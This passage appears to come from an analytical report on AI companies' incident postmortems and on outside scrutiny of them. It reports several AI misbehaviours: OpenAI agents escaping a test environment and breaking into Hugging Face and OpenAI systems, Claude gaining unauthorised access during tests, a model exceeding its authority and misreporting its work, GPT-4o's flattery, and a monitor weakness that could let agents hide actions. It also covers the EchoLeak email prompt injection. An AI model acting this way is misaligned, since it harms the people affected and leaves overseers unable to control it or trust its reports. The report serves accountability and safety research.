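In the table below, "given" means the company answered the question for the main faults it described. "Partial" means it answered for only some of those faults or left out something important. The GPT-4o column covers both of OpenAI's posts, and the Grok column covers xAI's thread of July 2025. The ratings exclude later findings by journalists and remarks by employees in forums.

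| | GPT-4o | Claude (2025) | Codex | Claude Code | Goblins | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Given | Given | Partial | Given | Partial | Given |
| Number of users affected | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cause | Partial | Given | Partial | Given | Given | Given |
| Evidence for the cause | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Given | Partial |
| Why tests missed it | Given | Given | Absent | Given | Partial | Absent |
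| Who decided, and on what grounds | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Harm to users | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Compensation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Given | Absent | Absent |
| Promised changes | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Partial |
| Data others can check | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Outside review | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

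Some of these marks are debatable. Grok gets "given" for cause because xAI named the update and the instructions it blamed, although it never explained why retired instructions were still in the code. "Given" also means only that the company provided an answer, which may be wrong. Anthropic gets "given" for the Claude Code timeline even though its own changelog shows that some subscribers had the lower default effort for two weeks longer than the report implies.

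The number of "given" entries in the table also doesn't measure how good a report is. Codex has only one, largely because OpenAI looked for a single large cause and reported that it had not found one. A company that confidently named the wrong cause would have more "given" entries.

### Causes and tests

All six explanations address the cause, and four name a specific change and explain how it caused the problem. They give much less evidence that the diagnosis is right. Only the goblin report includes measurements linking the suspected cause to the behaviour. Anthropic published a program that reproduces one of its three 2025 bugs. For Claude Code, it gave one test result, which covered one of the three changes. xAI described its method but not its results. So companies tend to explain mechanisms well, but readers usually have to trust the diagnosis.

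The type of fault explains part of the difference. An engineer can rerun faulty code and watch it fail, but a developer who suspects a reward signal may have to retrain the model to be sure. Ezell and colleagues use the GPT-4o update as an example of how little anyone yet understands how training choices lead to bad behaviour, because the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

Three of the reports explain in some detail why testing failed, which is more than one might expect companies to disclose. Admitting that testing failed is embarrassing, but probably less so than admitting a bad decision, because a company can promise a better test without criticising any of its managers. OpenAI did not explain why its own use of Codex and its product measurements had shown no problem.

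Two of the reports also leave Atlassian's question about earlier incidents unanswered. Anthropic blamed its slow start in both 2025 and 2026 on early complaints that looked like normal variation in user feedback. Its 2026 report doesn't mention the 2025 episode, so readers don't learn whether the tools Anthropic promised in 2025 existed by then or had helped. OpenAI's goblin report doesn't mention GPT-4o's flattery either, though the company blamed a reward signal in both cases.

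### Decisions and motives

No company said who had approved the faulty change. Four reports give some of the reasons for a decision. For example, OpenAI wrote that it had launched the GPT-4o update because the users who tried it liked it, and that it had not acted on the goblin problem in November because the numbers did not look alarming.

Aviation investigators routinely use a classification, described by Ezell and colleagues, that sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, the supervision and the organisation. AI companies mostly write about the first two. The clearest exception is OpenAI's admission that launching the GPT-4o update was "the wrong call", but OpenAI did not name the person or the level of management responsible.

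The engineers' rule against blaming individuals is a good reason to leave out names, but a company can still say that a product head or a safety committee made the decision after seeing certain results. Companies should be able to find this out if they log every approval to release a change, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend. The explanations also differ in whom they credit as author. Anthropic's 2025 report names the employee who wrote it, and Tibo signed the Codex report with his team. OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o and the goblins list only "OpenAI" as author. xAI's apology came from Grok's account on X, according to Engadget.

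Commercial reasons for decisions are harder to find in the reports than technical ones. OpenAI didn't mention how much its managers valued daily use, and Anthropic didn't mention the computing power it saved with medium effort. One of the instructions xAI blamed was for Grok to be engaging, but the company didn't discuss why it had wanted that. Anthropic was more open in 2025, when it said it used approximate top-k for performance.

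### Numbers and harm

None of the companies gave the number of people affected. Anthropic gave a share of Claude Code users for one of its three faults in 2025, and Tibo gave a share of sessions for one bug in Codex. In the short post on GPT-4o, OpenAI mentioned ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, but only to explain why one default personality can't suit everyone. The goblin report gives many percentages, but readers can't work out from them how many answers contained a goblin.

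Google tells its engineers that "a well-informed estimate is better than no data at all" and that a team that can't measure a problem can't know that it has fixed it. A company could also count complaints, as Atlassian does, which is much easier than judging answers. The Codex report comes closest to doing this, with its figure of more than 100 issues a day. But those issues came in after OpenAI had made reporting easier and asked for more reports, so they don't show how complaints had grown before that.

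The reports contain less about harm than about numbers. OpenAI listed several ways the flattering model could hurt people but described no actual cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the Claude Code bug that erased reasoning had probably used up some customers' allowances early. In its 2025 report, the company described the bad answers but not their consequences, such as a day lost to broken code. The omission matters little in the goblin case, because the worst effect OpenAI reported was that some people found the goblins annoying.

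Sidhu and colleagues' form has a separate field for people who were not using the system. This field would have been useful for the Grok incident, because Grok posted its replies publicly on X. The people it insulted and those who read the posts may never have used Grok. xAI apologised for behaviour that "many experienced" but gave no number for either group.

The Claude Code report was the only explanation that came with compensation. Anthropic reset usage limits for all its subscribers when it published the report. A reset is most useful to subscribers who have nearly reached their limit, and it doesn't help customers who have already cancelled.

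### Promises and checkable data

The row for promises is the most complete in the table, but most of the promises lack the deadlines and named owners that Atlassian wants. The Codex report is the best on timing. OpenAI said some fixes would arrive within days and others over the following week, and it promised a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in real use. xAI described repairs to Grok but no change to how it would test the next update.

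Five explanations contain details outsiders could check. Anthropic quoted the word limits it had added to Claude Code, so a programmer can run the model with and without them. xAI quoted the lines it blamed, but Willison (2025) pointed out that those lines did not appear in the system prompts the company had already published on GitHub.

No company reported an outside review of its explanation before publication. Anthropic came closest in 2025, when it worked with the Google engineers responsible for the TPU compiler. But they were helping to fix a bug and did not assess Anthropic's account of the whole episode.

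### How long users waited

OpenAI explained the GPT-4o failure about a week after releasing the update. Anthropic took 43 days in 2025 and 50 in 2026. By this measure OpenAI appears much faster, but counting from the date each company fixed the fault changes the comparison.

| | First faulty change | Full explanation | Days between them | Time from last fix to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 | 7–8 | 3 days |
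| Claude (2025) | 5 August 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 43 | Explanation came 1 day before the last fix was complete |
| Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 50 | 3 days, by Anthropic's dates |
| Grok | 7 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 4 | 3 days after xAI withdrew the update |

All four explanations appeared within a week of the end of the incident, as Google's example postmortem did. The long waits came from the time Anthropic took to notice, find and fix its faults. The delay is still a failing from the customer's point of view, but better tests would shorten it more than faster publication would.

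Even the time to find a fault is hard to compare. The GPT-4o update reached everyone within about a day and changed the tone of ordinary conversations, whereas Anthropic's first fault of 2025 affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Both Anthropic reports cover several faults with different starting dates. The waits for the three Claude Code changes were 50, 28 and 7 days. The 7-day wait, for the word limits, was as short as OpenAI's.

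The company also chooses which change to call the first faulty one. According to The New York Times, the late-March version of GPT-4o already flattered people too much. If the count starts with that version, OpenAI took about five weeks. If adaptive thinking contributed to Claude Code's decline, as the head of Claude Code suggested in April, the count starts on 9 February and comes to 73 days.

The table leaves out the Codex and goblin cases because OpenAI gave no starting date for either. OpenAI published the Codex report 46 days after launching the model that users blamed. It explained the goblins roughly five months after first measuring them, but for most of that time it had not found the cause.

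Companies also differ in what they treat as a full explanation. OpenAI described its account of GPT-4o as an early assessment and has not published a final one. Anthropic issued partial findings along the way in 2025. In a notice of 9 September, copied in Willison (2025), the company said it had resolved a second bug, which had affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, it corrected this account, adding that the bug had also affected Opus 3.

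Sidhu and colleagues would handle this with a series of linked reports, labelled initial, follow-up and final, so that readers can see which statements have changed. Waiting for certainty also invites speculation. Google warns that people who don't get an explanation will fill the gap with "the products of their imagination", and many of Anthropic's customers came to suspect that it was secretly saving computing power.

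### Reasons for leaving things out

Companies seldom explain their omissions, so outsiders have to guess at the reasons. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings. There are also more defensible reasons for withholding information, but each explains only some of the omissions.

Companies may omit some details to protect trade secrets. Competitors could learn something from the weights OpenAI gives its reward signals, or from the details of a training set. A company can reasonably keep these private and still publish the result of an experiment, such as how much less a model flattered people when engineers trained it without the suspect signal. Secrecy may also explain why Anthropic gave a percentage of Claude Code users, since a count would have revealed something about the size of its business, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave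 no figure at all in 2026.

Companies can't just publish conversations, because people tell chatbots about their health, their families and their employers' plans. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from supposedly anonymous data. But privacy is a weak excuse for leaving out counts. Anthropic could count misrouted requests without anyone reading them, and a company can report how many complaints it received without quoting any.

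Companies can also lose evidence by deleting data under their privacy rules. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage rules. If the 30-day rule applied, the requests misrouted on 5 August 2025 began to expire on 4 September, the day Anthropic deployed its fix. OpenAI and Anthropic also have agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping data longer when an incident needs investigation, but that helps only if somebody notices the problem before the data is deleted.

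A detailed statement can help people who sue the company, and this risk is most relevant to GPT-4o. The first of the lawsuits over suicides came in August 2025, more than three months after OpenAI published its long post, so OpenAI could only have been worried about future cases when it wrote the post. It still admitted that it had made a bad decision. Legal risk can explain why a company avoids describing individual victims, but it is a poor reason to withhold dates or the number of people who received an update. Even where it explains an omission, it is a weaker justification for one, because the omission protects the company and not its users.

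**Security.** Describing an attack that still works is dangerous, so a company has good reason to withhold the text of the attack, at least until it has fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it, but the public notices left out what an investigator would need to understand why the model had followed the instructions. Security is hardly a reason to withhold details of the six failures in the table, which the companies attributed to their own changes.

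Companies are right not to claim more than they know. OpenAI handled this well when it wrote that users' stored memories had sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Doubt can justify labeling a finding as an estimate or publishing it later, but not leaving a question out for good, because "unknown" is a useful answer. If Anthropic had investigated Claude Code's February decline and failed to explain it, users would have learned more from a statement saying so than they did from silence.

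These reasons do little to excuse the absence of outside review. Secrecy and privacy are arguments against publishing the records, but a reviewer could read them under a confidentiality agreement. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access for investigators, including visits to a developer's premises.

### The failures that never get a report

Users' complaints helped prompt at least five of the six explanations. The exception may be Grok, since xAI wrote that it had observed the bad posts itself, though they were already public by then. OpenAI published its goblin report only after press coverage and public speculation about the instruction in Codex, as PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* recounts. OpenAI might have published it anyway.

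This makes published reports a biased sample of failed updates. Suppose a company has 100 regressions, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. If users notice 16 of the obvious ones and four of the subtle ones, and the company explains everything they notice, it will publish 20 reports. Obvious faults will make up 80% of the reports but only 20% of the regressions. These numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones. A company that publishes many reports may have no more failed updates than one that publishes none, if its users are more alert or it is more willing to explain itself.

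Programmers are especially likely to notice a decline. They can see when code doesn't run, they keep logs, and they complain in public forums that the companies' engineers read. Three of the six explanations concern programming tools or began largely with programmers' complaints. A person who gets slightly worse advice about a lease, or a response in slightly worse Thai, has no obvious way to tell that an update was responsible.

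Automatic monitoring corrects this only in part. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents they studied in cloud services for generative AI. That figure excludes faults that neither caught. Companies could make it easier for users to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues found that five of 11 developers' public safety frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind and xAI, don't mention a reporting channel, though the companies may have channels that these documents don't describe.

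Public databases of AI incidents have a similar bias because they depend on news stories and volunteers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, and that most of its cases involved American companies' systems. A fault that no journalist or volunteer hears about won't appear in the database or on the company's blog.

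The reports also omit most faults that companies catch before release. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses to find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

Bad updates that companies never explain are hard to document because the companies hold most of the evidence. User complaints alone, such as those in the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, can't show whether the problem came from a faulty update, an overloaded server or the user's own computer. Outside researchers who monitor models can detect changes, but those changes aren't necessarily declines in quality.

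The best example of an omission is the late-March version of GPT-4o, which was flattering and which OpenAI restored, according to The New York Times. OpenAI has published two accounts of the April version but none that treats the March version as a failure. Without the newspaper's investigation, the evidence about the March version would be little more than users' impressions and a remark by Altman.

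The Codex slowdown that Fitch traced was better documented, but OpenAI explained it only in its release notes and a note attached to the fix. Without one persistent programmer, the fault might have lasted much longer.

Companies don't always explain a failure, even after a public outcry. xAI's programming tool Grok Build could upload the whole folder in which a user ran it to the company's cloud storage, and one person reported losing control of passwords, photos and private documents this way. The fault was in the product, not a model update, but users noticed and complained at once. xAI switched the feature off, and Musk promised to delete the data. The company also published the tool's source code and said it had respected the choice of users who turned uploading off. Willison wrote in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that he had still not seen an official explanation of why the tool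 uploaded the folders.

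## How outsiders check a report and its promises

People who ran Grok Build could find out that it uploaded their folders, but not why xAI had built it that way. Most outside checks likewise start with what anyone can observe a product doing. Learning more requires good records, a way to test the model, or help from somebody inside the company.

### Users' logs

Users can check a report against their own records without anyone's permission. Claude Code saves every session on the user's computer, and programmers who call a model through the API can store each request and answer. Because these records date from when the fault was active, they can include evidence that a tester can't produce today, such as an English answer from 27 August 2025 with Thai characters in it.

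One user's logs can show that a model's behaviour changed for that user, and roughly when. For example, the measurements in Laurenzo's issue date much of Claude Code's decline to February 2026, before the first change in Anthropic's report. But one user's logs can't show how many other customers had the same trouble. They also rarely show whether the weights, the prompt, the servers or the harness failed, because they record the combined effect of all four.

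The company also decides what the logs contain. In March 2026, readable reasoning disappeared from Claude Code's session files. Whatever Anthropic's motive, users lost the record they most needed just when they wanted to measure how much Claude was thinking.

Public documents fill some of the gaps in these reports. One of the dates in Anthropic's 2026 report conflicts with the company's changelog. Where a company publishes its code, an outsider may even find the fault, as Fitch did in Codex.

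### Repeated tests

A tester can ask a model questions every day through the public interface, using the same settings each time. This gives a baseline, which users' logs often lack. Running the test through both the product and the API also helps locate a fault.

Small tests, however, are slow to detect a drop in performance. Suppose a tester asks 100 new questions a day and the model normally gets half of them right. Chance alone typically moves each day's score by about five percentage points. The tester needs about 22 days of results before the change and 22 after it for a real drop of three points to reach twice its standard error. With 1,000 questions a day, just over two days on each side would be enough. OpenAI's flattering update was in full use for about three days and Anthropic's word limits for four, so the smaller test would still have been collecting data when the companies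 withdrew them.

After a rollback, only the company still has the faulty version. Outsiders can test whether the restored model still flatters people, as Adler did with ChatGPT, but they can't measure how much worse the withdrawn version was or test whether it would have behaved better without one of the changes in the update. A good score for the restored model therefore doesn't show whether the company's explanation of the fault is true.

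Answers that people saved before the rollback are still useful, but only for the questions they asked. For example, a tester who had saved maths answers from the April version of GPT-4o could not use them to tell how the model would have answered a user who had stopped taking medication.

Outsiders can recreate a fault in a prompt more easily than one in the weights, as long as the company has published the prompt and still offers the same model. To recreate a fault in the weights, they would need the company to lend or publish the weights.

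### Leaks and interviews

Outsiders can learn little about a company's decisions from logs and tests. They need a document or a person from inside the company to learn who knew about a fault and why a launch went ahead. The New York Times, for example, found employees who remembered a specific warning about GPT-4o's flattery, whereas OpenAI had described only a vague unease.

Such testimony is strongest when several people saw the same thing. Accounts from four employees who attended a meeting are good evidence of what happened there, but if all four heard about it from the same colleague, their accounts count for little more than one. Readers often can't tell which is the case when an article's sources are anonymous. Former staff may hold grudges, and staff who speak with the company's approval may leave out what would embarrass it. Interviews also explain little about the technical cause,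 because nobody can remember how far a reward signal shifted a model's behaviour. They also take time, and the Times investigation appeared seven months after the rollback.

Sometimes a failure damages another company, which then has its own records. On 29 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a technical account of an attack by OpenAI's agents, four weeks before OpenAI published its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found Hugging Face's account notably more technical, with specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. Most failed updates leave no other company with records. When a chatbot flatters someone, for example, only that person and the developer have them.

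### Investigators inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was a failure of testing rather than a bad release. OpenAI then let outsiders examine its records and allowed them to publish the terms of that examination.

Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out what they were allowed to do.

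They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already published for investigations of this kind:

- Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. This was reasonable, but also convenient for OpenAI, because other people had written the test.

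The agreement barred the investigators from examining anything else, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. These exclusions cover much of what a full post-incident report should explain, including how training caused the problem, why it was not stopped sooner and what the company promises to change.

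OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could partly confirm the end date, because Hugging Face had also reported cutting the agents off on 13 July and the transcripts were consistent with that date. They could not check OpenAI's reason for the start date.

OpenAI invited the team for two days, then for two more in early August and another two in the middle of the month. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which record everything an agent did and its written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of intrusion, so they can show how an attack unfolded but are a poor guide to how many agents stayed out of it. On the third visit, OpenAI added a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. It also supplied more than 70,000 messages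 and files that the agents had sent one another, and the team spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The extra days changed the findings. Until the last visit, the team thought a term that appeared throughout the records referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent. In a New York Times article, which The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days.

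### Checking the company's records

An investigator who relies on a company's records has to ask whether they are complete. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check is limited because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. OpenAI attested that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

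Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, 1,300 of them would contain about a billion words, which would take a person more than 30 working years to read at 250 words a minute. The team therefore had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

These assistants made errors that the team did not catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but wrote that they were not confident they would have detected it.

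After a rollback, outside testers can no longer query the withdrawn model, and the team had this problem even on OpenAI's premises. The main model in the incident accounted for about 95% of the agents, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The team could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the main model under different instructions to see what would change.

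OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and background on how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators wrote that, apart from the cuts they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

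They also changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they said they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry had affected some of their judgment calls. They stand by their conclusions. Readers can allow for some softening of the language, but can't see the earlier drafts to judge how much there was.

### What OpenAI's own report left out

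OpenAI published its report on the same day, and the investigators had not seen it beforehand or checked its claims. Forlini looked for what the report left out. OpenAI had not printed the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and did not answer a question about it. The report included no code, and none of the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. It was almost entirely prose, with a technical timeline at the end.

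The outside investigators filled part of this gap by quoting many of the agents' messages and describing the instructions, which had told the agents to use only one permitted approach to each task. But a description is less useful than the text, because a few lines can matter. In the Grok and Claude Code cases, the companies traced failures to no more than three lines of a prompt.

OpenAI's most damaging admission was about events before the dates the investigators covered. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that, according to the company, an internal team had noticed its models reaching the open internet in late May. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It deserves credit for disclosing the lapse, but nobody from outside has examined who received those signals or why the tests continued, so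 readers have only the company's word for its explanation.

### Was it a good precedent?

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson used similar words and said the company would learn from it for future investigations.

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, was much less satisfied. In the Times article that The Indian Express republished, he said that the investigation "only covered a small part" of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. That break-in continued until 19 July, six days after the end of the period the investigators examined.

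Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected more generally to the limits on access. Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI, pointed out that outside assessors already have access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

The article says that OpenAI "dictated the terms". That fits the dates, and it fits the place because the team could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. It seems too strong for the questions, since most of them came from METR's earlier proposal.

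The two sides are mostly judging different things. OpenAI handed over unredacted transcripts and supplied more records after complaints about gaps, but it excluded the subjects on which its managers had the most to answer for. A later investigation could get the same access to records without the same limits on subjects. Readers also have reason to discount the investigators' praise somewhat, because their future work depends on companies inviting them back.

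### METR's reviews of other safety claims

A company can also let outsiders compare the full version of a safety document with the public one. Anthropic did this with a risk report, which assesses the dangers its models pose. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

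The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

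Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its claims, but not whether that evidence was complete. For an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied other materials along with the unredacted document.

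Giving evaluators more access doesn't always mean the public learns more. METR's evaluators saw internal data and interviewed staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to report the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

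Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

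OpenAI allowed even less disclosure in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from that summary. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

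An outside inspection can bring missed incidents to light before the inspector reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in August staff assembling transcripts that METR had requested came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

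### Promises and later conduct

Outsiders can check a company's promises in the same ways they check its report, but some promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a promised document has been published, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is giving testers' opinions more weight, because they don't attend the meetings where that would happen.

| Promise | What happened later | Verdict |
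|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025: test for sycophancy before release | Results for GPT-5; no system cards for routine updates | Partly kept |
| OpenAI, May 2025: let bad behaviour block a launch | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled; GPT-5.6 released with a known tendency to overstep | Partly kept |
| OpenAI, May 2025: announce subtle changes and known limitations | Some limitations published; the goblin habit not announced | Partly kept |
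| OpenAI, May 2025: let volunteers try some updates early | Promised only "in some cases" | Not checkable |
| OpenAI, May 2025: give hands-on testing more weight | Decided in private | Not checkable |
| OpenAI, July 2026: a detailed postmortem on deleted files within days | A further account about five weeks later | Broken |
| Anthropic, September 2025: publish a postmortem | Published five days later | Kept |
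| Anthropic, September 2025: test quality continuously on the live system | Three faults missed in 2026, all in another layer | Not checkable |
| Anthropic, September 2025: better tools for investigating complaints | Users' reports helped in 2026, after weeks of delay | Not checkable |
| xAI, May 2025: publish Grok's system prompt | Published, but without the lines blamed in July | Partly kept |
| xAI, May 2025: prevent unauthorised prompt changes and tighten code review | An update restored old instructions by accident | Not checkable |
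| xAI, May 2025: monitor Grok constantly | Staff noticed the July posts, but Grok kept answering for hours | Partly kept |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes a test for sycophancy, on which the main model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). So the company had built a test and used it on a major new model within about three months. But the published scores don't show what result would have stopped the launch.

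System cards also don't cover smaller updates. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it describes its safety tests in system cards for "big new launches". The update that went wrong that April was routine, and an equally flawed later update could be released today without a card. OpenAI concluded in the same post that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but it still distinguishes between big and small launches when it publishes system cards.

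OpenAI has clearly kept its promise to block launches over bad behaviour once, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authority and reported its work less honestly than its predecessor. OpenAI had also made a harder promise, to act on testers' judgment "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The cancellation didn't test that promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra had also done badly in formal evaluations. In April 2025, OpenAI had a model that pleased its users but that a few experts disliked, and no public case shows it holding back a model in that situation.

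OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that it went beyond users' instructions more often than GPT-5.5, which may have broken the company's promise to treat behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch. But that promise doesn't require OpenAI to block every model with a fault. Without a published threshold for blocking a launch, readers can't tell whether OpenAI weighed the risk carefully and got it wrong or gave it little weight.

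OpenAI's announcements have become somewhat fuller. Its release notes for a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode warned of occasional drops in audio quality, a kind of limitation it had promised to mention. But in November 2025 it measured a rise in its models' mentions of goblins, and it said nothing publicly until users found the instruction about them in Codex the following April. The habit was harmless, but OpenAI had promised to communicate changes "whether 'subtle' or not".

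### Anthropic

Anthropic could have kept its promise to test quality continuously and still missed all three faults of spring 2026. It made the promise after failures in its serving system, but the later faults arose in Claude Code, so tests that sent ordinary questions directly to Anthropic's servers would have passed throughout.

There is slight evidence that Anthropic kept its promise to run continuous tests. In April 2026, it wrote that it had been able to confirm "immediately" that the API and the serving system were unaffected, which such tests would allow.

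A fairer criticism is that Anthropic applied the lesson of 2025 too narrowly. It had learned that its evaluations could miss a real decline and that tests should follow the same route as customers' requests, which for many programmers goes through Claude Code.

Anthropic's 2026 promises cover the product. They include a waiting period for any change that might make Claude less intelligent, and an improved version of the company's code review tool for customers as well as staff. Customers can see whether the improved tool is released, but they would have trouble telling whether a change had gone through the full waiting period.

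### xAI

Less than two months before Grok's antisemitic posts in July, xAI had promised stricter review to stop employees from changing the system prompt without authorisation. By xAI's account, nobody did so deliberately in July, and an update to other software brought back retired instructions. Either the update passed the stricter review, which was therefore inadequate, or the review covered only the prompt file and left another way to change Grok's instructions. xAI did not disclose which happened, so outsiders can't determine whether it broke its promise or kept one that was too narrow.

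xAI had also promised constant monitoring. Its staff did notice the July posts, but Grok apparently kept answering for hours afterwards. Monitoring is of limited use if the people watching can't switch the system off, or don't.

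## What laws and voluntary agreements require

No law required xAI to make those promises or to explain the July posts. California, New York and the European Union have since passed or begun to apply rules on reporting AI incidents, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for disasters, and most failed updates are far less serious.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
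|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No duty to publish |

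California's law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), their developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
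- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

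Press summaries have both overstated and understated what the law covers. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of reportable incidents, but most of those would cause too little harm to qualify. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the reporting duty as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophes, which leaves out the fourth kind of reportable incident.

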